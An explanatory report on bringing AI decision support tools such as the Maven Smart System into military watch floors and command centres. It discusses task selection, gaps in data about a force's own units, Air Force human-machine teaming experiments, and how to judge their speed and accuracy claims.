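# Bringing AI decision support into military watch floors and command centres

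## What a watch floor does and what AI tools now do there

A watch floor is a room where military personnel work in shifts around the clock, monitoring events, reporting them and starting the response. Each person on shift, or watchstander, has an assigned role. The room may be in a battalion's tent or a fleet's headquarters. Since about 2020, armed forces have been putting AI decision support systems (AI-DSS) into these rooms. An AI-DSS is software that uses AI to gather data, produce findings or recommendations and pass on the decisions that people make. It formally leaves the decision to a person, unlike an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Whether that person really decides depends a good deal on which task the organisation gave the software, how it tested the software with a crew, what the crew learned about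 the outputs, and what procedures they have for when an output is wrong.

### One shift

The Company Leader's *The Brigade Battle Captain* (2021) describes the watch floor of a brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers. It is an informal guide by a US Army officer who learned the job during a month-long exercise. The battle captain, whose nearest naval equivalent is the watch officer, runs the floor. The immediate team is a voice radio operator, a second operator for digital messages, and a battle NCO. The battle NCO is an experienced sergeant who manages the room and stands in for the battle captain when necessary.

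Representatives of the specialist staffs sit around them. Intelligence follows the enemy's activity, fires handles artillery and missiles, and logistics tracks supplies and transport. Air, electronic warfare and protection also have representatives, and other units send liaison officers. There may also be a legal adviser, who judges whether a proposed action is lawful. The legal adviser may outrank the battle captain, but the battle captain represents the command team when it is absent and, as the expert on manoeuvre, may still have to overrule the adviser.

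Radio calls, digital messages, situation reports from subordinate posts and requests for help arrive throughout the shift. The Company Leader's *The Battalion Battle Captain* (2023), which covers the level below a brigade, sums up the battle captain's job as receiving information, working out what merits further action, and distributing the result. Distributing means briefing the right leaders and updating the common operating picture, the shared display of where friendly, hostile and other forces are and what they are doing. If a request for an emergency helicopter evacuation arrives while artillery is firing and a drone is collecting imagery in the same area, the battle captain has to keep the helicopter, the artillery fire and the drone clear of each other, inform the people who need to know, and assign tasks.

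When someone asks to re-task artillery or divert another scarce asset, the battle captain connects them with whoever has the authority to approve the request, but is not a decision-maker. This matters when planning to install software that makes recommendations, because the watchstander who reads a recommendation can often only pass it on.

The events a commander must hear about also depend on the kind of operation. In a low-intensity counter-insurgency, a single soldier killed or wounded triggers a serious incident report, but in large-scale combat the same event may not affect the commander's next decision. A tool therefore cannot rely on a fixed list of important events to flag.

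The battle NCO runs the changeover between shifts. The incoming crew can read the common operating picture for themselves, but it is a poor record of requests still waiting for an answer or reports the outgoing crew was unsure about. The planners also hand over to the floor when a plan becomes the current operation. The battle captain prepares for this by attending the orders briefing and the rehearsal, leaving the battle NCO in charge of the floor. This teaches the battle captain how events should unfold, which makes it easier to recognise when they do not.

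According to The Company Leader, the Army gave battle captains no formal training for the position, and few officers arrived ready for it. The officer who wrote the guide had never served on a staff. This is one person's experience, and other units will differ, but a project may be wrong to assume that the crew is experienced and has attention to spare for a new tool.

Command centres also differ by service. A maritime operations centre is the decision hub of a numbered fleet. Its staff run campaigns at sea and manage the fleet's task forces (Posey, *Accelerate Human-Machine Teaming in the Maritime Operations Center*). An air operations centre plans and directs air missions on a repeating cycle, and its main product is a daily order that assigns each aircraft its missions. An army command post controls a land unit's current battle, often from tents or vehicles that have to move, and a unit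 may have more than one post. *The Role of the CTCP in a LSCO Environment* (Hinkle, 2025) describes a battalion's logistics post that monitors current operations partly so it can take over the main post's functions.

### What the software does

Computers helped with military decisions long before the current wave of AI. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. It follows rules that people wrote, and the same input always gives the same output. Newer systems use models that extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data. They adapt better to varied conditions, but people often find it hard to trace how an input leads to an output.

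The literature has no agreed definition of an AI decision support system (AI-DSS). *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, offers the most practical definition. It lists six functions and counts a system as an AI-DSS if it performs all of them.

| Function | What the software does | Example on a watch floor |
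|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in data of many kinds and keeps a knowledge base current | Combines position reports, imagery, weather, readiness data and chat messages |
| Generate | Produces information suited to one user's role | Shows an air defender which aircraft might be a threat and which units could intercept them |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and workflows | A watchstander arranges a screen around one assigned task |
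| Automate | Carries out steps that follow from a decision | Drafts and formats a situation update or a change to orders |
| Share | Gives other authorised users all or part of the knowledge base | Filters a report to fit the recipient's clearance |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing systems | Reads the status of artillery units from the Army's artillery command system, with no retyping |

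Several of these functions need little or no AI. Moving data between two systems without retyping is ordinary software engineering, and so is a configurable display. This makes it harder to judge what AI has achieved on a watch floor. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that the Maven Smart System, the AI-DSS that Palantir builds for the US military, had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. A crew that used to copy figures between eight programs would work faster with one, even without using its AI features.

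The automate function deserves the closest look from anyone responsible for safety. In Army use, Maven automatically sends target information and fire orders to artillery units once a human has approved. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call manual re-entry slow and error-prone, and it surely is. But someone who retypes an order also reads it, so a headquarters that removes this step should ask whether the people doing it were catching mistakes.

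Nadibaidze and two colleagues sort the systems differently, by what the output is for. Descriptive systems organise and present data about what has happened. Predictive systems estimate, for instance, what an adversary will do next. Prescriptive systems recommend a course of action, meaning a worked-out option for dealing with a situation, with the forces, timing and support it needs. A single product can do all three, and a watchstander moving between screens may pass from description to advice without much noticing. The researchers are also wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software helps, when in their view the software can also diminish the human role.

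### Classifiers, optimisers and language models

Several quite different kinds of software run behind the displays. Most of the AI output a watchstander sees in an AI-DSS comes from a classifier, an optimiser or a language model.

A classifier puts a label on a piece of data, such as "truck" on a patch of a satellite image. To build one, people label many examples by hand, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside a model so that its labels match the human ones as often as possible. The trained model can then process images nobody has labelled. It gives each candidate object a score, and the display shows a detection wherever the score passes a chosen threshold.

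Project Maven began in April 2017, when the Pentagon set it up to apply computer vision to drone video that human analysts had until then watched themselves. By 2019 US drones in the Middle East had gathered more than four million hours of video. Thousands of people helped label and prepare the data, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues, and by the end of 2017 intelligence units were using the results against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Commanders once waited hours for new satellite images, but Stanley says they now see them within minutes, with the detections already marked. AI tools can also analyse data other than images. Skynet, a US National Security Agency programme, reportedly used phone records to score people in Pakistan on how closely their movements and calls resembled those of couriers for terrorist groups.

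An optimiser matches resources to tasks. Users give it a list of the available resources, the rules a plan must obey and a measure of how good each match would be. In the simplest case, let *v*ᵢⱼ be the value of sending aircraft *i* to target *j*, and let *x*ᵢⱼ equal 1 if the plan does so and 0 if it does not. The optimiser looks for the plan with the largest total of *v*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ over all pairs that assigns each aircraft and each target at most once. With ten aircraft and ten targets, there are 3,628,800 ways to give every aircraft its own target.

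Real air planning is far more complicated. Planners match each target to a weapon, the weapon to an aircraft, and the aircraft to a crew, escorts and refuelling tankers. Often the best match is not available for every target, and they have to repeat the process. This is a large part of why the US air tasking cycle takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the day's flying. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose using an AI-DSS for the allocation step, which they consider ideally suited to it and compare to the scheduling that parcel companies do. They found several newer Air Force planning tools, some with AI, but none that appeared to manage the whole cycle.

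An optimiser's plan is optimal only by the values somebody entered. If those values don't account for the fleet needing its long-range missiles next week, the plan may use them all today.

A language model learns patterns from a very large body of writing, then produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. On a watch floor it can condense a night's message traffic into half a page, answer questions about it, or draft a report for a watchstander to correct. The Pentagon's general portal for AI tools, GenAI.mil, offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI.

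These programs fail in different ways. A classifier may miss a truck or mistake a shadow for one, while a language model may write a fluent sentence that no incoming report supports. Both kinds of output can appear on the same display, so it helps if the operator (the person using the tool) knows which kind of program produced each item.

Operators also make mistakes by trusting these outputs too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants, either by following wrong advice or by missing something the system did not flag. Algorithm aversion is rejecting automated advice that is good enough to follow.

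### How far adoption has gone

Maven's spread is the best documented. The XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters, first tried the system in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022 Maven was central to the corps' targeting, where 20 people did work that had taken about 2,000 in 2003. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has helped run the programme, put the number of active users at 20,000 in 2025. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that by early 2026 licences were held by every combatant command, the headquarters that direct US forces of all services in a region or for a particular function. In September Defense One reported that all of them were using Maven to analyse intelligence and operations data, after a year in which it had helped speed up strikes in the war with Iran. The Pentagon is now extending it to logistics, readiness,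 supply chains and budgeting.

The Marine Corps went further on 1 October 2026, when a new licence opened Maven to every command in the service, including the reserves. The previous licence covered only selected units, and only on the military's secret-level network (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). About 5,500 Marines had used the system in the month before an August training summit. The service has also replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. This changes watch routine more than a new map display does, because situation reports are one of the things a watch floor exists to produce, and a crew must still file them if it loses the application.

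Most of these numbers come from officials responsible for the programme, and most measure access. A licence count shows how many people could log in, but not how many watchstanders rely on the tool during a difficult night or whether it improves their decisions.

NATO's version of the Maven Smart System reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). It had met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, and a security board had separately cleared it for the classified network. Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, omits "technical", but the word matters because the rollout to subordinate headquarters was still to come. The NATO version can run models from France's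 Mistral and the American company Meta, and it keeps its data on NATO servers. Its developers and users built more than 50 applications on it during 2025. In a 2026 exercise it automated the scripting of events and the opposing force's responses, which is useful but quite different from the work of a live watch.

Other countries have their own systems. Ukraine's Delta combines reports from many sources on a shared map of the battlefield. Israel has used Gospel and Lavender to generate possible targets, and China is experimenting with AI-DSS at the strategic and tactical levels. Outsiders know much less about how crews work with any of these systems. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that it is often hard to establish which technologies a system contains, let alone what part it played in a particular decision to use force.

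The US Navy is trying to standardise its watch floors while it adds AI to them. It has ten fleet maritime operations centres and wants all of them fully certified by 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Navy Targets Full Certification of Fleet MOCs by 2027* (2026). Vice Admiral Mike Vernazza, whose command is responsible for training and equipping the centres, described a future in which a commander sees sensor data, open-source intelligence and social media in a single view, while AI suggests options and pairs weapons with targets. He was vaguer about the present in GovCIO Media's *Navy to Codify Data-Driven Warfare in Upcoming MOC Manual*, which covers a manual planned for 2026, saying there was "probably some AI to be done" in operational planning.

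By April the Navy's account was more definite. In GovCIO Media's *Inside the Navy's Push for Resilient, AI-Enabled Command Centers* (2026), Rear Admiral Susan BryerJoyner said the centres were already using AI to make sense of large volumes of data, generate courses of action, and exchange data between machines to set off automated sequences. It is hard to tell from this how many of the ten centres have such tools or how heavily their crews use them.

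A fleet's satellite link may also go down, or an enemy may cut it, a problem that an office on land mostly avoids. BryerJoyner proposes keeping enough computing power and stored data on site for a centre to carry on until it can reconnect. The Navy is also considering portable centres, ranging from a few hard cases that fit on an aircraft to seven shipping containers with the full set of equipment. It has not decided how many to buy, where to put them or how crews would use them.

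## Choosing the task and getting the data the tool needs

A project has to start with one decision, the person who makes it, and what that person needs to know at the time. Nobody can build software for a job as broad as the battle captain's, or tell afterwards whether the software helped.

### Breaking the work into decisions

The US Air Force's Transformational Model is a worked example of this. It lists the decisions that command involves and the information each one requires. Companies and military programmers use the list to build AI tools. The model is not itself an AI, although Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* could easily give that impression. A team of officers began it in 2022, after the Air Force secretary asked for specific, measurable improvements to command and control, as one of the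 team's leaders recalls in the Mitchell Institute's *Fireside Chat* (2024).

The full model has 52 decision functions in four groups: battle command, battle planning, battle analysis and battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. The better-known figure of 13 covers only battle management, which roughly means directing forces during an operation. Examples in AFCEA's *Air Force Pursues ABMS Modeling Effort* include parsing orders and plans, searching an area and applying priorities.

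The Air Force has so far focused its published trials on three of the 13. Suppose a friendly aircraft reports engine trouble over the sea.

The first function, "perceive actionable entity", works out what anyone could do about the aircraft. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the output as the actions that are "possible, permissible, and desirable". Here they might be diverting the aircraft to a nearer airfield or sending a rescue force. The second, "match effectors", ranks the assets that could carry out each action. For the rescue, it might put a helicopter ahead of a ship because the helicopter would arrive sooner. The third, "generate battle courses of action", adds the support that each pairing of action and asset needs from start to finish, such as refuelling and an escort for the helicopter.

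A mistake in the first function carries into the other two. If the tool never lists rescue as an option, they will produce a detailed plan for something else, so the definition a developer works from matters. Henley's 2025 account includes rescue and resupply, but *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) defines the first function as recommending actions against a "target", and DefenseScoop describes it as deciding whether an object should become a target. A company that builds from either narrower definition may deliver a tool that proposes only strikes.

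Breaking the work down like this lets a buyer ask companies for software that performs one function in one setting, when it might otherwise have invited them to send whatever they had. The buyer can also time a crew on that function without the software and then with it, as the Air Force has done in its experiments. Brigadier General Luke Cropsey, who ran the buying side, warned at the Mitchell Institute event that people without a defined target assume anything new must beat what they have.

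The list is still a theory about how battle managers think. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who led its development, told DefenseScoop in 2025 that he was not sure it had completely transformed the Air Force's modernisation. Some of a watch floor's work may also not fit any one function on the list. For example, a battle captain who attended the rehearsal and senses that events are departing from the plan is not obviously performing any of them.

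### Picking one for the tool

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco look for tasks that require a lot of data, coordination and staff time. Among these they favour the slowest, because it limits the speed of everything that follows. Speeding up a different step may only lengthen the queue in front of the slow one. They chose ammunition resupply as a case partly because the Army's artillery can now find and engage targets so quickly that it may run out of shells.

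Choosing a frequent task also helps, mostly because it produces more evidence of the tool's reliability. A team that uses a tool daily will have about 90 results to examine after three months. If the task comes up twice a year, the team may still not know how reliable the tool is when the software is due for replacement.

The choice of task also depends on whether a person can check the answer, and how long that takes. Suppose a task takes *H* minutes by hand, checking the tool's output takes *C* minutes, and a fraction *p* of outputs are unusable, so that someone has to do the task by hand. The average time with the tool is *C* + *pH*, which saves time only if *C* is less than (1 − *p*)*H*. If the task takes an hour by hand and one output in five is unusable, the average is 22 minutes with a ten-minute check and 62 minutes with a 50-minute check. This assumes that the check catches every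 bad output, so the real case is somewhat worse.

Some properties of an output are far easier to check than others. Anyone can confirm that an allocation plan doesn't send the same aircraft to two places at once, but confirming that no better plan exists may be close to impossible without a second optimiser. A crew therefore often has to accept a plan that breaks no rules and looks sensible.

The harm an error does depends on what happens next. A poor summary of overnight messages wastes some time if the watchstander still has the messages. If a tool drops an entry from the no-strike list, which records the places that forces must not attack, people may die before anyone notices. Drafts are generally safer than actions, because staff can still change an ammunition order that is waiting for approval.

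The time available for a decision affects both how much a tool can help and how well people can check its output. When a crew has two minutes to respond to an unidentified aircraft, a tool could help a great deal, but nobody will have time to examine its reasoning. If a decision can take two days, checking is easy, but the gain may be small. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that a headquarters can use the time it saves to react faster or to review more options. It would be wise to decide between these before the tool arrives, since the pressure will usually be to react faster.

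By these criteria, drafting the daily ammunition order is a good first task because it draws on many reports, recurs often, and leaves a logistics officer time to correct the draft. Identifying the unknown aircraft is a bad first task, even if the demonstration is impressive.

### The XVIII Airborne Corps

The XVIII Airborne Corps chose targeting, which it already practised as a sequence of decisions: find possible targets, identify and locate them, keep only the lawful ones, rank them, assign each to a firing unit, and fire. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps and its contractors built the Maven Smart System around this sequence during a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco interviewed participants and watched one of the development exercises in June 2023.

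In a modest early test, soldiers used commercial satellite images and an algorithm to find one inflatable tank, in the open, at the corps' base in North Carolina. The system passed the location to a Marine missile unit, which hit the tank, according to C4ISRNET. The pass took 743 minutes, or more than 12 hours. Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, dated the test to December 2020 in a talk that MeriTalk (2024) reported, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put the first experiment in August. They may be referring to different events.

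By August 2024, Cogbill said, the corps could pass a target in under a minute. He did not break down the original 743 minutes, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better image recognition and how much from getting an Army computer to exchange data with a Marine one.

Some of the credit belongs to how the corps ran the project. The Army had first assigned Maven to an intelligence brigade. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the Pentagon team, wanted to connect intelligence to operations and found a willing partner in the corps' artillery. General Michael Kurilla, the corps commander, judged progress more by how efficiently the corps could process targets than by software milestones. Developers had 90 days to make changes before the next exercise showed whether they worked. The project sometimes gave two companies the same task and compared the results.

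Probasco's original wording is narrower than most later versions of the claim that 20 people did the work of 2,000. Probasco wrote that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its own cell, had "demonstrated an ability to match the performance" of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff.

The smaller number covers only the people inside one cell during exercises, while the larger one appears to cover everybody who supported a cell during a war. Probasco found at least 21 software and AI companies contributing to Maven, some with engineers sitting beside the soldiers, but the 20 don't seem to include any of these companies' staff. The people who labelled the training images or who run the satellites aren't included either.

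The conditions also differ. Government Executive's *Air Force assesses impact of Iraq campaign* (2003) reports that the US and its allies flew 41,404 sorties in 2003 with 1,801 aircraft, not counting helicopters. The targeting cell dealt with only part of that campaign, but its work involved real aircrews, real civilians on the ground and an enemy who moved. Probasco does not say how many targets either cell processed or got wrong, perhaps because the figures are classified. Networks, satellites and ordinary software also improved in the two decades between the two cells, so a comparison with 2003 cannot isolate what AI contributed.

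Later accounts mostly omit the qualifications. C4ISRNET wrote that 20 soldiers had managed the same workload, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) wrote that 20 people had accomplished work that required 2,000. Maven seems to have greatly reduced the staff one experienced headquarters needed in its targeting cell, but the comparison is no basis for deciding how many people another headquarters can do without.

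Army leaders also have a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people working separately split these evenly, each person has 72 seconds per decision.

### Why data about one's own forces is the obstacle

Maven already had much of the data it needed for targeting, because intelligence agencies have spent two decades learning to share imagery and sensor reports quickly. Armed forces also share the positions of their own units, but they are much worse at sharing data on how many shells a battery has left, which trucks are running or which pilots are qualified for what. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider this a bigger obstacle than writing the software.

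In their ammunition case, planners forecast what the artillery will fire, collect reports of what each unit has, prepare an order, and then plan how to move the shells. Maven can help with the forecast because it holds the current and planned targets. But the unit reports, which cover stocks and expected needs for up to 72 hours, have a reputation for being incomplete and wrong. In Breaking Defense's *Army's Scarlet Dragon exercise adds commercial data to battlefield data flows* (2026), an officer of the same XVIII Airborne Corps says logistics data can be inaccurate and 18 to 24 hours old when it reaches the corps.

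That delay can ruin a plan. Suppose a battery reports 500 shells and then fires 20 an hour. It has 140 left after 18 hours and 20 after 24. A tool that treats the report as current will send the trucks to another unit.

The second case is the 72-hour air tasking cycle. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco went through its stages and judged where an AI-DSS could help. The middle column below shows their proposals.

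| Stage, with hours before flying | What a tool could do | Data it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets (60 to 36) | Replace separate spreadsheets and slides with one current list | Intelligence, damage reports, the no-strike list |
| Choosing weapons (48 to 18) | Gather what is available; people still plan the mission | Weapon stocks, aircraft condition, crew qualifications, fuel |
| Allocating aircraft (48 to 18) | Generate a schedule in minutes for people to revise | All of the above, plus tankers and supporting aircraft |
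| Writing orders (18 to 12) | Draft the orders, with versions for partner nations | The finished schedule, call signs, radio frequencies, release rules |

The target list locks 36 hours before flying. Adding a target after that means pulling an aircraft from another mission, which changes its tanker, its escort and perhaps several other missions. Planners rarely have time to work through all of this by hand. One of the two researchers saw the delay repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion. They estimate that allocation, including human review, might take a few hours instead of the current 12 to 18. The 12-to-18-hour figure comes from a 2005 dissertation, but the researchers compared its description of the process with the Air Force's 2024 manual and found the two much the same.

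The paper's example shows how one missing fact can undo a fast plan. A target requires four AGM-158B missiles. The tool finds a squadron with two available pilots and two available F-35s, each able to carry two of the missiles, so the squadron looks like an exact fit. But a pilot needs a specific qualification to use this missile, and the squadron keeps the records of who is qualified in its own files.

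Each of the two pilots can deliver two missiles if qualified and none if not, so the squadron can deliver four only if both are qualified. The tool has no data on whether either pilot is. If four in five pilots hold the qualification, and each pilot's status is independent of the other's, the chance that both hold it is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. A plan that needs all four missiles would then fail about one time in three, even though it looks certain on the screen.

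Developers have to decide what the software does with such a blank. If it treats an unknown pilot as qualified, it may schedule a mission that cannot happen. If it treats the pilot as unqualified, it hides from the planner a squadron that might have been the best choice. Marking the gap on the plan is safer, because the planner can call the squadron to check. But an air tasking cycle routinely involves hundreds of targets, and a few calls for each would use up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

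The data exists but is in the wrong place, as it was during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. "We had the data, but we didn't know where it was," Lieutenant General Dennis Crall said in AFCEA's *Afghanistan Evacuation Data Affects JADC2 Future*. His staff needed several days to replace laborious manual aircraft tracking, in which they had little confidence, with an automatic feed.

Units worry that if they share their data, outsiders will misread it, miss its limitations or find mistakes in it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider these concerns reasonable but want the data's owners to help design how the tool uses it. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its components to publish catalogues of their data and instructions for getting access to it. It has issued similar orders for about 20 years. Combining the data also creates a security risk, because a single store showing which units are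 short of ammunition would be very valuable to an enemy.

Older systems can also make it harder to get a new tool the data it needs. The Air Force has built its daily air orders with the same core software since about 2000, and a new tool must exchange data with that software or replace it. Of the newer planning tools that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco identified, only one appeared to run on live data in actual air operations centres. New equipment can have data problems too. When the XVIII Airborne Corps tried the Army's latest intelligence ground station in spring 2026, it found several in how data moved to and from the station.

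All this suggests that, before buying anything, a project team on a single watch floor should take one real decision from the previous month, list every fact the crew used, and record who held each fact, in what form and how old it was. If half the facts came from telephone calls, the project should probably begin with those.

### Fitting the workflow or redesigning it

A team can fit the tool to how the crew already works, or redesign the work around what the software makes possible. In the ammunition case, a tool fitted to current practice might fill in the usual stock report for a sergeant to approve. A redesign might replace the periodic report with stock levels that update as guns fire and a draft order that is always ready.

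The designers of the Transformational Model lean towards redesigning existing processes. They told DefenseScoop (*Air Force develops new model for battle management*) that companies had been demonstrating software built on flawed or outdated processes, which could help commanders make bad decisions sooner. Analysts who watched command staffs at work could describe the process but could not tell whether it was any good.

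Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think a tool has little chance of adoption unless it supports existing procedures, but that the larger benefits come from new workflows and changes in who may decide what. Speeding up one step achieves little if the result still waits hours for the same approval.

For most watch floors, it seems better to fit the tool to the existing procedure before changing the procedure. The crew keeps a method it knows while it learns where the tool fails, and the project can compare the old and new ways of doing the same task. If the procedure and the software change together, nobody can tell which one made the difference. The risk is that the project stops there, and the crew only fills in an unnecessary form more quickly. The XVIII Airborne Corps now starts from the decisions its commander will have to make and works backwards through the staff's procedures, which is a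 good way to find such forms.

Having operators and developers in the same room helps with either approach. Soldiers using Maven noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate as the weather changed, and directly told the developers, who improved it for a range of conditions. At other times, operators switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. Probasco also watched company engineers teach soldiers the system while noting which features annoyed them. A written requirement would probably have missed most of this, because people leave out the parts of their job they do without thinking. In the Air Force's May 2026 experiment, developers sat directly behind the operators and changed the software between sessions.

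The arrangement has drawbacks. Engineers may tailor a tool to the habits of the few people they sit beside, who are often keener and more experienced than the next crew. Some companies worked on Maven at a loss or before they had a contract, which smaller firms may not be able to afford. A unit can also come to depend on an on-site engineer who may not be there on a night shift two years later.

### Sharing data with allies

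Working with allies makes data harder to share, because their networks may be incompatible and their secrecy rules may conflict. Countries also limit what their forces may do, and coalition staffs have tracked these limits, called caveats, in "enormous spreadsheets", according to CSET's *Coalition Operations*. An optimiser without the caveats could assign a partner's aircraft to a mission its government forbids, much as one without qualification records could assign an unqualified pilot.

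Maven can limit what each user sees by role and clearance, which helped NATO members take part in a 2023 Scarlet Dragon exercise. But access controls don't resolve what a government is willing to share, and CSET's researchers found that the main obstacles were political or bureaucratic. NATO's version of Maven received initial security approval in six months and full approval in a year, while approval on US networks can take 18 months. Some allies now face criticism at home for buying from American companies such as Palantir and want AI systems under their own control, so a future coalition could have to connect several tools.

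## Trying the tool with a real crew before relying on it

Once a project has a task and the data for it, the team needs to find out whether a crew works better with the tool than without it. The US Air Force has been testing this since April 2025 in a series of two-week experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Each 2025 experiment covered one decision function from the Transformational Model. Software teams build prototypes for that function, and air battle managers try them in simulated combat. The Air Force holds the experiments in an unclassified office in Las Vegas so that companies and allies can take part.

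### The Air Force experiments

DASH-1 tested tools for working out what actions are possible in a situation. Four companies and a team of Air Force programmers built them. US and Canadian battle managers first worked through a scenario with only their existing equipment, then through a similar one with the prototypes. Henley reports that the average decision took a seventh of the time. The software responded to more than twice as many dilemmas as the people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with an error rate officials described as "on par with human error".

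The crews did the unaided run first, so they had already practised by the time they used the tools. The second scenario may also have been easier. Practice alone is very unlikely to have made them seven times faster, so the tools probably helped, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the tools from that of practice.

DASH-2, in July 2025, was about choosing the best weapon system for a target. Crews tried software from six companies and one Air Force team in 45-minute simulations. Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force in the group that runs DASH, gave the best-known result in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). People produced three options in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The software was therefore about 120 times faster at delivering a set of options and about 400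 times faster per option.

Colonel John Ohlund, the group's director, gave a much lower figure in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, saying that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. Neither officer explained the difference. Ohlund's figure might include the time people spent reading the options and choosing one, since a sixteenth of 16 minutes is one minute, but this is a guess. A watch floor should measure the time from when a request arrives to when the decision is sent out, including the reading and choosing.

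Officials also described the tools' accuracy differently. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reported that it was on par with human performance. Days later, Claude told reporters that the tools' options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a tool proposing an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud. Noticing such a mistake takes some expertise, because the rest of the plan may be sound.

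Both descriptions could be true. If people also made many mistakes, the software could match their error rate and still produce many bad options. The Air Force did not publish the human error rate for DASH-2. Even at equal error rates, the side that produces far more options will make many more errors in total. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Ohlund said that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, but did not say whether it was one of these two companies. At that rate, 6,000 options would contain about 1,800 bad ones, or about 90 for each problem. Ohlund added that one change to the algorithm would have raised validity above 90%, which would still leave up to 600 bad options.

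No crew will read 300 options for one problem. The software ranked them, so the quality of the few at the top matters most. The chances that each of these is valid are unlikely to be independent. For example, a tool that ignores cloud may put infrared weapons in all of the top three places, leaving the crew with no good option. If the chances were independent and each of the three had a 70% chance of being valid, all three would be bad less than 3% of the time, but a shared error could make this more common. A test should therefore report how often the first option was valid, and how often at least one of the options the crew would realistically look at was valid.

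In DASH-3, in September 2025, crews from the US, Canada and the UK had to produce complete courses of action, including supporting forces. Their problems included planning an air strike, rerouting aircraft whose home base had been damaged, and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met that standard.

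The MASH experiment of May 2026 (the M stands for "Multi") combined the three functions. Six companies and the Air Force's own programmers supplied the software, and Space Force personnel worked beside the battle managers. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that each simulation used three tools from different makers, with a program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passing data between them. Captain Adam Sochia, one of the battle managers, said that a task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they could do five or six in that time. That week also gave the team practice and the developers time to improve the software.

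Neither Henley nor DefenseScoop gives a validity figure for MASH, and Ohlund said the data analysis was still "ongoing". The figure would be especially useful because errors can accumulate along a chain of tools. If three tools are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). At 97% each, all three are right about 91% of the time. A project therefore has to test the whole chain, even if each component is good.

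### How far to trust 97% against 48%

The DASH-3 result is the most impressive of the series, but Ohlund listed serious qualifications in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave crews unfamiliar problems involving several services and only an hour to solve them. Most participants had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had received about 20 pages of briefing documents. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered parts of them, while the best tools retained everything.

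So 48% is probably a poor estimate of how an experienced crew performs on its usual work, where the software's advantage may be much smaller. The result is more relevant to a crew facing an unfamiliar problem. Such problems are common in war, so the finding is still useful, but it doesn't justify replacing a routine procedure that the crew already performs well.

The data was also artificial. Real performance figures for weapons and sensors are classified, and getting new software approved for a classified network can take months, so the organisers used unclassified approximations. This probably hurt the performance of the people, who were used to real systems and numbers. The effect on the software is harder to judge, because the substitute data may have been tidier than a live feed or may have lacked details that a good tool could use.

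The company behind the winning tool had prepared its data unusually well. It had put everything into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into something its software could process. The 97% therefore reflects both the software and this preparation, while the time of under a minute presumably excludes the time spent preparing the data. A watch floor that can't repeat that preparation whenever the situation changes shouldn't expect either figure.

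Another gap is that the DASH-3 simulation could not fully include weather, even though a problem with cloud had come up in DASH-2. Staff introduced weather by hand, for example by announcing an airfield closure or a delay. The high score is therefore weak evidence that the tools now avoided weapons that don't work through cloud.

Reporting only the best of several tools also makes the result look better than it is. Suppose six tools are equally good, each with an 85% chance of producing a valid option, and judges examine 30 options from each. The highest score will average about 93% because one tool usually gets lucky. The Air Force hasn't published how many options the judges examined, so readers can't tell how much luck contributed to the 97%. Testing the winning tool again on new problems would show this. The comparison also sets the best software against typical people, and the best crew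 might have done considerably better than 48%.

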